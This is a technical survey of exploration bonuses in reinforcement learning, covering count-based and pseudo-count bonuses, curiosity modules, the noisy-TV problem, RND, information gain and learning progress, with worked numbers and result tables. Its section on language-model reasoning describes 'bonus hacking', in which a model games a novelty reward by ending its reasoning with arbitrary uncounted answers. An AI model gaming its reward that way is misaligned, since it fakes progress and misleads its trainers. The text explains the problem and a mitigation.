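Even where a bonus is needed, β = 2H² is usually larger than necessary because it comes from a worst-case bound. In Kolter and Ng's test on a chain of five states with H = 6, the theorem requires β = 72, but the best value they tried was 2.5. At that setting, the agent earned more than MBIE-EB at its own best setting. A strong but mistaken prior hurt performance because it gave the agent a poor model and raised N, which shrank the bonus.

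Kolter and Ng's agent is within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a polynomial number of steps. The bound on the remaining steps is smaller than MBIE-EB's, but the two bounds use different standards. Like a Bayes-optimal agent, Kolter and Ng's agent may never find the best policy for its actual environment.

Kolter and Ng prove that an algorithm cannot be PAC-MDP if its bonus fades faster than 1/√N, that is, if it stays below β/N^p for some p > ½. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise, and a second arm always pays slightly less than 3/4, which the agent knows. After N pulls, the first arm's average can easily be too low by an amount on the order of 1/√N. A bonus that has faded faster than that no longer offsets this error. The agent then switches to the second arm and never pulls the first again, so it never corrects the mistake. If the difference between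 the arms' average payoffs is small enough, this happens with probability at least 0.15.

Such a mistake loses a little reward at every step, indefinitely. Whether preventing it justifies a bonus that decays more slowly depends on how long the agent will act and how much reward the extra exploration loses.

### What a slowly fading bonus costs

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which earns 0.1 less on average. The agent already estimates both rewards correctly, but it adds a bonus of β/√N to its estimate for the worse action, where N is the number of times it has taken that action. If we ignore the better action's bonus for simplicity, the agent prefers the worse action until N reaches (β/0.1)², when the bonus has fallen to 0.1.

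| Bonus | Visits to the worse action | Task reward forgone |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | 100 | 10 |
| 2/√N | 400 | 40 |
| 1/(1 + N) | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2/(1 + N) | 19 | 1.9 |

If one action yields Δ less reward than another, an agent with the bonus β/√N takes the worse action (β/Δ)² times before giving it up, and loses β²/Δ in total reward. Doubling β therefore quadruples the loss. A smaller gap also increases the total loss, because the agent takes longer to give up the worse action. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.05, it takes that action 400 times and loses 20 units of reward. These losses are for a single choice, and an agent may face a similar choice in thousands of states.

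The better action's bonus spreads the loss over a longer period. If both actions have a bonus with β = 1, the agent has visited the worse action only about 50 times by the time it has visited the better one about 580 times. As the better action's bonus fades towards zero, visits to the worse action still approach 100.

Some of this loss is useful, because a real agent doesn't start with correct estimates. If each action gives a reward of either 1 or 0, the average of 100 tries is typically within 0.05 of the true value, so an agent needs roughly that many tries to detect a gap of 0.1. But if each action always gives the same reward, one try of each shows which is better, and nearly all the remaining visits are wasted. The bonus is the same in both cases because it depends only on the visit count.

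### Pseudo-counts

Counting works only if states recur. In a video game, the exact picture on the screen almost never repeats, so nearly every state has a count of zero and looks equally new. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the actual count with one derived from a density model, which learns to assign a probability to each picture.

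The method has three steps. When the agent sees a picture x, it records the probability ρ that the model gives x. It trains the model on x once and records the new probability ρ′. Then it finds the count that would explain the change. If x had occurred N̂ times in n̂ observations, one more occurrence would raise its share from N̂/n̂ to (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Setting these equal to ρ and ρ′ and solving gives the pseudo-count:

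N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the model assigns x a probability of ρ = 0.02 before observing it once more and ρ′ = 0.03 afterward, the pseudo-count is about 2. If ρ′ is only 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because another observation barely changes a model that has already learned x well. If the model generalizes across similar images, a familiar room with an enemy in a new position also gets a high pseudo-count.

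Bellemare and colleagues tested this in *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the real count. But it was only a fraction of the real count, which reached 1,285.

In their main experiments, the bonus was

β r_I = 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01)

The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new picture, 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100. The best-known result was in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get through rooms full of traps before scoring. Most published agents averaged close to zero points. The agent with the bonus learned within 50 million frames to navigate 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

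The result was a large advance in 2016, but the bonus wasn't the only change. The agents also learned partly from each episode's actual return, not just from estimates of the next state's value, and this improved results even without a bonus. Bellemare and colleagues picked the five games in the experiment because random exploration does badly in them, so the result doesn't show how the bonus affects performance on Atari games in general.

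*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, describes a method by Tang and colleagues that converts each state to a short code and counts how often each code occurs. Martin and colleagues computed pseudo-counts from the features an agent uses to represent a state, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

### Which guarantees a learned count loses

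If the density model only records how often each state has occurred, the pseudo-count equals the real count and the theory of MBIE-EB still applies. With a learned model, the theory applies only under further conditions, and some of its assumptions fail.

The model must never give a picture a lower probability after training on it. Otherwise the pseudo-count is negative and the bonus may be undefined. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the simple density model with a neural network, notes that the theory also requires the model to learn more slowly as it sees more data. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the ratio of the pseudo-count to the real count converges to a constant if, among other conditions, the model's rate of learning falls in proportion to 1/n after n observations.

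A pseudo-count can stop growing if the density model's learning rate stays fixed. Suppose that each observation moves the model's probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that observation. The pseudo-count is then N̂ = ρ(1 − α)/α, where ρ is the state's probability under the model. With α fixed at 0.001, a state that makes up 1% of the agent's experience has a pseudo-count of about 10, however often it recurs. After a million steps the real count is 10,000, which would give a bonus of 0.01β, but the bonus β/√N̂ is still about 0.32β. The agent would keep giving up task reward to explore indefinitely.

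Even a well-behaved pseudo-count doesn't restore MBIE-EB's guarantee. The proof assumes a finite number of states and an agent that solves its model almost exactly. The Atari agents learned approximate values with a neural network and had no model to solve. Their bonus also depended only on the picture, so an untried action in a familiar room earned nothing extra. Bellemare and colleagues said they were confident that pseudo-counts could support similar proofs in large environments, but didn't supply one. The bonus in these agents measures how familiar a picture is to the density model, which may differ from how well the agent knows what its actions will earn.

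### Rare answers in language models

Since 2025, researchers have also used count bonuses to train language models to reason. The model writes a solution to a problem, for example in mathematics, and a program rewards it if the final answer is correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition adds that token to the text. The transitions are deterministic, so the model only has to discover which texts earn the reward.

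Exploration is a problem here partly because the reward usually comes only at the end. Another reason is that reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs less varied, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes. A model that has settled on one way of answering may never produce the correct solution to a harder question.

Whole solutions, like pictures in a game, almost never repeat, but final answers do. Song and colleagues therefore count answers in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025). If the model has given answer a to question x a total of N(x, a) times, the bonus is

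r_I = min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

The training signal is the reward for correctness plus β r_I, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. An answer earns a bonus of 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth time.

This rewards the model for ending its usual reasoning with an arbitrary number that has not yet been counted. To prevent such "bonus hacking", Song and colleagues leave the final answer out of the policy update, so training changes only the probability of the reasoning that led to it. The model can then earn a larger bonus only by reasoning in ways that lead to rarer answers.

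The bonus is useful at first because this kind of training doesn't credit an attempt with what the model could learn from it later. But the 1/√N rate comes from averaging noisy rewards, whereas a reliable checker settles whether an answer is right in one check. Repeating a wrong answer then gives the model no new information about that answer, yet its fourth appearance still receives a bonus of 0.5. Once the model has found the correct answer, a new wrong one has no value for that question but still receives the full bonus of 1. A slower decline may still make sense, since a neural network may need many updates before it acts on the result of a check, and practice with unusual reasoning may help on other questions.

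Exact counts also miss similarities. Two solutions can reach the same answer in different ways, and open-ended tasks such as writing a story have no short answer to count. Tuyls and colleagues instead compare solutions by their internal representations, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes a text, and give a larger reward to a solution whose representation is far from the others. Like pseudo-counts, this method can measure the novelty of texts that never repeat exactly, but it shares their weakness that distance inside the network may not match usefulness for the task.

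Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, say that count bonuses can be effective but need careful tuning against the task reward. They instead change the task objective to pass@K, the probability that at least one of K solutions is correct, because users often draw several solutions from a model and need only one to be right.

This objective already rewards variety. Suppose that on questions the model can't tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right otherwise. If only one attempt counts, the model should always answer A. With two attempts, always answering A still succeeds 60% of the time, but answering A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 raises pass@2 to 76%, the highest possible. A variety bonus that pushed the model to an even split would lower it to 75%.

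Takashiro and colleagues' method consistently outperformed both standard training and a method that rewards randomness in the model's choices on five mathematics benchmarks. But pass@K gives no signal when all the sampled solutions are wrong. On questions that hard, a bonus may still be the only thing that leads the model to try something else. A designer can keep the bonus from biasing the final model by training a separate novelty-seeking explorer.

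## Prediction-error curiosity and the noisy-TV problem

A designer can use prediction error as the bonus, as Schmidhuber first did, instead of estimating counts. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error tends to be large in unfamiliar places and to shrink as the agent revisits them.

When observations are images, the next one can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to novelty. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict the position of every leaf, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect anything it does.

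### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues' solution, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), predicts a reduced description of the image instead of its pixels. They want this description to include whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as a car with another driver, but to omit things like the leaves. After each move from s to s′ by action a, the module does three things:

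1. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, its features, written φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model guesses from φ(s) and φ(s′) which action the agent took.
3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and a.

If the forward model's prediction is φ̂(s′), the bonus is

r_I = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The inverse model determines what the features contain. When the agent turns left, the whole view shifts, so features that record the layout of the view help to identify the action. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so recording them doesn't help. The forward model alone could not train a useful encoder, because an encoder that gave every image the same features would reduce the forward model's error, and therefore the bonus, to zero. Training the inverse model rules out such an encoder, because the action can't be identified from features that never change.

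This training doesn't guarantee that the features include the car. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that such features may leave out important things the agent can't immediately affect.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in VizDoom, a 3D game, on a map of nine rooms where the only reward is 1 for finding a vest. They ran each method three times. When agents started 350 steps from the vest, those without a bonus never found it, and neither did those whose bonus was the error in predicting pixels. Agents with ICM achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two of the three.

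In a second test, the agent started 270 steps from the goal, and white noise replaced 40% of its image. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score, but the pixel-predicting agent struggled with a task it had solved without the noise. This is good evidence that ICM can ignore noise outside the agent's control. However, the noise filled the same part of the image wherever the agent went, so it made no place more surprising than another. The test doesn't show what happens when noise comes from one place and the agent can choose to stay there.

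### Why the error on noise never falls

An agent may be uncertain about what comes next because it lacks data (epistemic uncertainty), as when it doesn't know what is behind a door, or because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty), as with a coin toss. More data can remove only the first kind. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes the noisy-TV problem as a failure to tell the two apart. An agent with a bonus for surprise stays in front of a television showing static because it can never learn to predict the next frame.

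For squared error, the two kinds of uncertainty appear as separate terms. Let ŝ be the model's prediction of the next observation s′. Then

E‖s′ − ŝ‖² = ‖E[s′] − ŝ‖² + E‖s′ − E[s′]‖²

The first term on the right is the distance between the prediction and the average outcome. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it falls to zero. The second term is the variance of the outcome, which doesn't depend on the model. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) calls this kind of remaining error the "irreducible noise floor".

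Suppose each pixel of the static is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error per pixel is 0.25. A screen of 84 by 84 pixels then has an expected total squared error of 1,764 on every frame, however long the model trains, while the error for a blank wall falls to zero.

Other measures of surprise have the same problem. If the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened, even a perfect model leaves an average bonus equal to the entropy of the outcome, as Burda and colleagues note in the *Large-Scale Study*. They add that the error also stays high in an environment that isn't truly random if the agent can't see the information it would need, or if its model is too simple to use it.

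### A television with a remote control

ICM handles moving leaves because their motion doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Hou and colleagues distinguish such noise, which is already present in the environment, from noise the agent triggers, for example by pressing a button on a remote control.

Suppose the button switches the television to one of ten still pictures at random. The only visible difference between pressing it and doing nothing is that the picture changes. To identify the action, the inverse model needs features that differ from one picture to another. The forward model can't predict those features, because the next picture is random.

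For instance, let the features be ten numbers, with a 1 for the picture on the screen and a 0 for each of the others. The best prediction is 0.1 for every number. Its squared error is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, and the bonus is half of this, so every press earns 0.45, however many times the agent has pressed the button before. Restricting the features to what actions affect excludes the leaves, but it still includes the television picture because the button changes it.

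### How strong the pull is

Even a small bonus can outweigh the task reward if it never fades. Suppose the television gives a bonus of β r_I = 0.02 at every step and γ = 0.99. Watching forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. A task reward of 1 that takes 50 steps to reach and then ends the episode is worth only about 0.6. Even if the agent could collect that reward every 50 steps forever, it would be worth only about 1.5. In either case, an agent that estimates the returns correctly will stay with the television.

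Each step of delay reduces the agent's discounted task reward by about 0.006, so the agent will leave only if the bonus is smaller than that. If the bonus shrank as 0.02/√N, where N is the number of steps spent watching, the agent would watch for about 10 steps and then go to the goal. The permanent bonus never exceeds 0.02, but it keeps the agent watching indefinitely.

These figures assume that the agent already knows about the reward. Before it finds the goal, it estimates the task return as 0, so only the bonuses for exploring elsewhere can draw it away from the television. Those bonuses fade as the agent explores, so a permanent bonus from the television well below 0.006 may be enough to keep the agent from ever finding the goal.

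### Payment for worthless information

The noisy television distorts the agent's choices in much the same way as a double-counted bonus, although strictly speaking nothing is counted twice. The bonus rewards the agent for seeing which random picture comes up, but this information doesn't help it make any later decision, or even predict the next picture.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this "the curse of curiosity". A complex environment contains far more information than an agent can gather in its lifetime, so an agent that gathers it indiscriminately may spend all its time on facts it will never use. The paper cites Howard's 1966 remark that losing all your money in the stock market and having whale steak for supper convey the same amount of information if they are equally probable. Measures of surprise depend on probabilities and leave out what is at stake.

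This limits the test for double counting. Hiding the picture from the agent wouldn't change its estimate of task return. But in the ten-step example, hiding the test result also made no difference to the fixed-belief agent, even though that agent needed a bonus. The designer still has to find out whether the information has any value to include in the bonus.

### The original experiment

The noisy television was a thought experiment until 2018, when Burda and colleagues put one in a simulated environment for the *Large-Scale Study*. They had trained agents on curiosity alone in dozens of games and other simulated environments, and they designed this test because they hadn't seen the problem in the games.

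The environment was a 3D maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Without a bonus, it did not find the goal in any trial. With a prediction-error bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random. They tested two versions of the bonus, one that predicted ICM-style features of the next image and one that predicted features from a fixed random network.

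The television drastically slowed learning in both versions, but agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough. The delay is hard to quantify because the published results are learning curves without summary figures. Controllable noise can seriously harm this kind of agent's learning, though the agent can sometimes escape it. Whether it does depends on how large the noise bonus is relative to the task reward, and on whether the agent happens to find that reward.

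### Random Network Distillation

Later that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the network has to predict. Random Network Distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it converts each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor f̂ trains on the observations the agent encounters and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the predictor's error:

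r_I = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target's outputs can be arbitrary, as long as the predictor learns to match them on familiar observations and not on others. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error shrank as the number of training examples of that digit grew. Ordinary training did not generalize well enough for the predictor to copy the target perfectly, which answers the objection that it might learn to make no errors even in new places.

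RND's error therefore behaves roughly like a count-based bonus. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) treats RND as a simple case of optimistic value learning, in which the value function predicts how much novelty the agent will encounter later. But RND measures how unfamiliar an observation is, and the designer chooses its scale relative to the task reward. Burda and colleagues didn't derive the bonus from the possible error in the agent's estimate of task return, the way Strehl and Littman derived β/√N.

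Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error:

- The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
- The thing it has to predict is random.
- It lacks necessary information, or is too simple to represent the answer.
- Training fails to find the best predictor that the network could represent.

A novelty bonus should respond only to prediction error that comes from having too little training data similar to the current observation. Random network distillation (RND) avoids error from randomness because its target is a fixed function of an observation that the predictor also sees. It also avoids error from an inadequate model, because the designer can choose a target that the predictor is able to match. The bonus can still include error that remains because training failed to fit the predictor to the target.

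To test whether this matters, the researchers replaced only the agent's RND prediction problem. The alternative network had to predict random features of the next observation from the current observation and the action. The agents played Atari games with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

| Game | No bonus | Predicting the next observation | RND |
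|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent whose bonus was its error in predicting the next observation did worse than an agent with no bonus. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across, because the game might repeat an earlier action. Every crossing therefore produced a large prediction error, as a noisy TV would. ICM's features probably wouldn't have helped, because they must encode the agent's position to identify its actions. With RND, the bonus for entering either room faded as both became familiar.

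The comparison isolates the prediction problem better than the maze experiment does. Its noise comes from sticky actions, a training method meant to stop agents from memorizing a sequence of moves, and wasn't added to trap a curious agent. The comparison also shows that the damage depends on the game. The two bonuses performed about equally well in three of the six games tested, including *Venture*, where both were far better than no bonus.

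### Which noise still attracts RND

RND handles randomness well when the possible observations are all familiar. If a remote control picks one of ten still pictures at random, the predictor eventually learns the target's output for all ten. After that, no picture produces much error, even though the agent still can't tell which one will appear.

Static is different because it keeps producing new observations. A screen of 84 by 84 black or white pixels can show 2^7,056 different frames, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. The predictor must match the target on frames it has never trained on, and the bonus lasts until it can do so for static in general. How long that takes depends on the network and the kind of noise. This error is epistemic, because the target's output for each frame is fixed and enough data could in principle remove the error. In practice, the television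 may show new frames faster than the predictor can learn to handle them. Exact visit counts have the same weakness, since every new frame has a count of zero.

| Source of noise | Bonus for predicting pixels | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static that the agent can't affect | lasts | little or none | lasts while new frames look unfamiliar |
| A remote that picks one of ten still pictures | lasts | lasts | fades |
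| A remote that shows a new random picture each time | lasts | lasts | lasts while new pictures look unfamiliar |

### A maze with a noisy room

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (October 2025) tested RND with noise of this kind in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They used an 11-by-11 maze with four rooms, with the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. In the bottom-left room, the agent's observation included an extra number that changed at random between 0 and 11 at every step. Everywhere else, this number was 0.

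One agent used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that adjusts a policy directly, with a reward for reaching the goal and an RND bonus weighted half as much. The other used single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL), which uses no task reward or separate bonus. SGCRL learns a representation of states from the order in which the agent visits them, and steers the agent towards states whose representation resembles the goal's. States the agent has visited without reaching the goal gradually lose this resemblance, so the agent moves on to others.

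Coverage is the share of the maze's cells that an agent visited, here within 300,000 steps.

| | PPO with RND | SGCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Success without noise | 90% | 98% |
| Success with noise | about 80% | about 90% |
| Coverage without noise (121 cells) | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Coverage with noise (371 cells) | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The RND agent's high coverage was a sign of distraction here, although high coverage normally indicates good exploration. The researchers counted each value of the random number as a different cell, which raised the total from 121 to 371. The increase implies that the noisy room's 25 cells became 275, leaving 96 in the rest of the maze. An agent that visited every cell outside the noisy room and none inside it would have a coverage of only 0.26. The RND agent's 0.91 is about 338 cells, so at least 242 of them were in the noisy room, and most of those differed from one another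 only in a random number irrelevant to the task.

The RND agent also spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the SGCRL agent did, even after finding the goal. Without the noise, its coverage was lower than SGCRL's, so it isn't generally the more thorough explorer.

The noise reduced success much less, by about 11% for RND and 8% for SGCRL. In a small maze with a well-rewarded goal, an agent can waste a lot of time and still usually reach the goal. The difference between the two reductions is weak evidence that RND suffered more, because the averages may come from as few as five runs. The two agents also differ in much more than the bonus, so RND may not account for the whole gap in coverage.

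Bastankhah and colleagues also ran a test without noise, in which the agent could move freely along a third dimension of the maze. The start and the goal were both at zero on that dimension, so the agent never needed to move along it. PPO with RND visited 65% of the 1,331 cells, and SGCRL visited 40%. The agent controlled its position in this extra space, so even a bonus that ignored random noise perfectly could have rewarded it for exploring there.

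## Rewarding what is learned instead of what is surprising

Static surprises an agent at every step but teaches it nothing. Information gain rewards the agent only for learning, measured by how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs.

Let p(M|h) be the agent's belief in environment M after history h, and let h′ be the history with one more action and observation. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, define the information gained as

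r_I = Σ_M p(M|h′) log₂( p(M|h′) / p(M|h) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one, in bits. It is never negative, and it is 0 when the belief stays the same.

Suppose an agent tosses a coin that it knows to be fair. Each result has a probability of one half, so the surprise is −log₂(½) = 1 bit on every toss. But the agent gives the fair-coin environment a probability of 1 both before and after the toss, so the information gain is log₂(1/1) = 0.

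If the agent instead doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every bias equally likely, the first toss again has a surprise of 1 bit, but the expected information gain is 0.28 bits. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the next toss still has a surprise of 1 bit, but its expected information gain is only about 0.007 bits.

The expected gain is a difference between two entropies:

expected gain = H(next observation) − average over M of H(next observation | M)

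The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see. The second is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty it would still have if it knew which environment it was in. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic part. For the fair coin the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, and for the first toss of the unknown coin it is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

Sun and colleagues show that in a finite MDP the expected information gain from trying an action falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of tries plus the weight of the prior. This is faster than 1/√N, so by Kolter and Ng's result an agent that simply added this gain to its reward could permanently abandon a good action.

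### Three ways to estimate it

An agent can plan for information as it plans for reward. If g(h, a) is the expected gain from action a, then the best total obeys a recursion like Bellman's:

q(h, a) = g(h, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of q(h′, a′) ]

An action can now be worth taking because it leads somewhere informative, even if the agent learns nothing on the way. Calculating an action's value exactly is rarely possible. With four actions and ten possible observations, looking five steps ahead means checking about 100 million sequences. Sun and colleagues therefore hold the agent's beliefs fixed during planning and update them after each real step. They prove that in a finite MDP where every state can be reached from every other, the ratio of the approximate value to the exact one approaches 1 as the agent gains experience.

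When the model is a neural network, the beliefs are about its weights. Houthooft and colleagues built VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration) on this idea in 2016. Their network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, and the bonus is the divergence between the distributions before and after an observation. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out that updating such a distribution takes a lot of computation for a large network, and that the agent can't compute the bonus until it has seen the result of its action, which makes planning ahead difficult.

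Ensemble disagreement avoids both problems. The designer trains several networks on the same data and treats each one as a possible environment. The expected gain is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose one network gives a 100% probability that a door will open and another gives 0%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the expected gain is 1 bit. If both networks instead give a 50% probability of heads for a fair coin toss, the expected gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

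In a small regression example, Caron and colleagues made the data noisiest in the middle of the range. The total uncertainty of the ensemble's prediction peaked there even though data was plentiful, while disagreement among its networks stayed low. But disagreement can also be low when the networks share a mistake.

Caron and colleagues also prove that an information-gain bonus fades to zero as the agent's beliefs settle on the true environment, so values learned from r_E + β r_I approach those for the task reward alone. But the fading can be slow. For one class of models, the guaranteed rate after n observations is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where d is the number of inputs to the model and α measures how smooth the environment's dynamics are. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data when d/α = 4 and 1,024 times as much when d/α = 8.

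### Learning progress

A cheaper approach needs only one model and no probabilities over environments. The agent earns a bonus when its prediction error falls:

r_I = error before learning − error after learning

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, describe this as a move from rewarding what surprises the agent to rewarding what it "is coming to understand". They use this distinction to argue that current language-model agents don't explore curiously, because drawing more varied samples from a network with fixed weights changes what the agent tries but doesn't improve any model of its surroundings, so there is no progress to reward. They leave open whether processing a growing context could count as such an improvement.

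The simplest way to measure learning progress is to train the model on a new observation and compare its error on that observation before and after. This measure can still reward noise. Suppose the model stores one prediction for each pixel and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new value. If the prediction for a pixel of static is 0.5 and the pixel is 1, the update moves the prediction to 0.55, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the agent receives a bonus of 0.05. The bonus in this model is always a tenth of the prediction error, and because the static stays random, the agent receives about the same bonus on every later frame.

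Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which Hou and colleagues proposed in September 2025, avoids this by measuring the error on observations the model hasn't yet trained on. A second network learns to predict, for each observation and action, the main model's error before its latest update. The bonus is the log of that predicted error minus the log of the current model's actual error on the new observation. On static, the two are equal on average, so the bonus averages zero. If the predicted error on a wall is 0.2 and the actual error is now 0.1, the agent earns log 2, or about 0.69. Because of the logarithm, it would earn the same for a fall from 0.002 to 0.001, even though that improvement is much smaller.

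Hou and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, that an idealized version of this bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain, but the lower bound still allows an observation that carries less information than another to earn a larger bonus.

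### Learning Progress Monitoring with and without noise

In the first test of LPM, one starting image always led to an exact copy of itself, and another led to a randomly chosen picture of a different digit. The LPM bonus for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A method that estimates the noise and subtracts it from the prediction error took about 400 steps, and until then it gave the two images different bonuses.

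The second test was a 3D maze with 2,176 states and no task reward. In one version, a wall showed static. In another, a random photograph replaced the agent's view when it stood still. LPM visited the most states in both noisy versions, about 1,434 and 1,340, averaged over ten runs. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from states seen earlier in the episode visited the most, 1,276. LPM visited about 1,269, judging from its overall average.

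The third test shows more clearly the downside robustness to noise can have. A car moves back and forth in a valley, and the researchers divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. In the noisy version, the agent can use an extra control that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers, so an agent attracted to noise stops exploring. The table gives the share of bins visited, averaged over five runs.

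| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |

ICM's collapse fits the earlier argument that its features can't exclude noise the agent triggers itself. Noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four of the six rival methods explored more than LPM without noise. LPM's lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points across runs.

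These tests measured coverage. Only the Atari experiments measured task reward, and LPM had the best results in four of the six games. When idle actions triggered random photographs, LPM's score in *Space Invaders* fell by 3.9%, while the score of the method that had led without the photographs fell to zero.

### Subtracting the noise that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang proposed Curiosity-Critic in April 2026. They start from a broader aim than improving the latest prediction, which is to reduce the model's error on everything the agent has seen so far. Checking every past observation after each update would be far too slow. But if future improvements aren't discounted, the successive errors on any one observation cancel in pairs, leaving the error when the agent saw it minus the error at the end of training. The bonus is therefore

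r_I = current error − expected final error

The final error isn't known in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic trains on the model's error just after each update. For static, the critic's estimate quickly settles near the noise floor, and the bonus disappears. For a learnable pattern, the final error is close to zero, and the bonus lasts until the model has learned the pattern.

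Their test is a 30 by 30 grid in which each cell shows 200 black or white pixels. In the learnable half, each cell shows the same pattern on every visit, while in the other half the pixels are random each time. The agent starts on the border between the halves, takes 35,000 steps, and has no task. The score is the model's average error on the learnable half, over five runs.

| Bonus | Final error (lower is better) |
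|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise floor | 1.74 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

The agent with a prediction-error bonus learned almost nothing about the learnable half, since a model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5 = 7.07. The two RND agents differ only in what they observe. Position contains no noise, whereas the random pixels keep looking new.

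One-step learning progress did much better than prediction error but worse than random moves. Bhaskara and Wang blame the high variance of a measure based on a single observation. The pixel calculation suggests another cause, because their version also compares errors on the observation the model has just trained on. The network in the experiment shares its weights between cells, which may be why the two bonuses didn't perform equally badly.

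Random moves are a strong baseline here because no walls block the way into the learnable half. Curiosity-Critic still beat them, and it spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in that half, compared with 43% for random moves. With the true noise floor the figure was 95%, so the critic's estimates could be improved. If the critic sets the floor too low for a noisy cell, the agent keeps returning and collects the data that corrects the estimate, but setting it too high for a learnable cell is harder to correct because the agent has little reason to go back. Bhaskara and Wang haven't tested the method on complex images, and an accurate model doesn't necessarily lead to success at a task.

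### The alarm environment

Experiments like these mix the effects of a bonus with the difficulty of learning to maximize it. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026), Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett separate the two by asking what an agent would learn about its environment if it maximized each intrinsic reward perfectly and had no task reward.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In play mode, the display responds to button presses with digits and random colours, but never shows whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. It also knows the rule behind the display from the start, so it has nothing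 to learn from the display.

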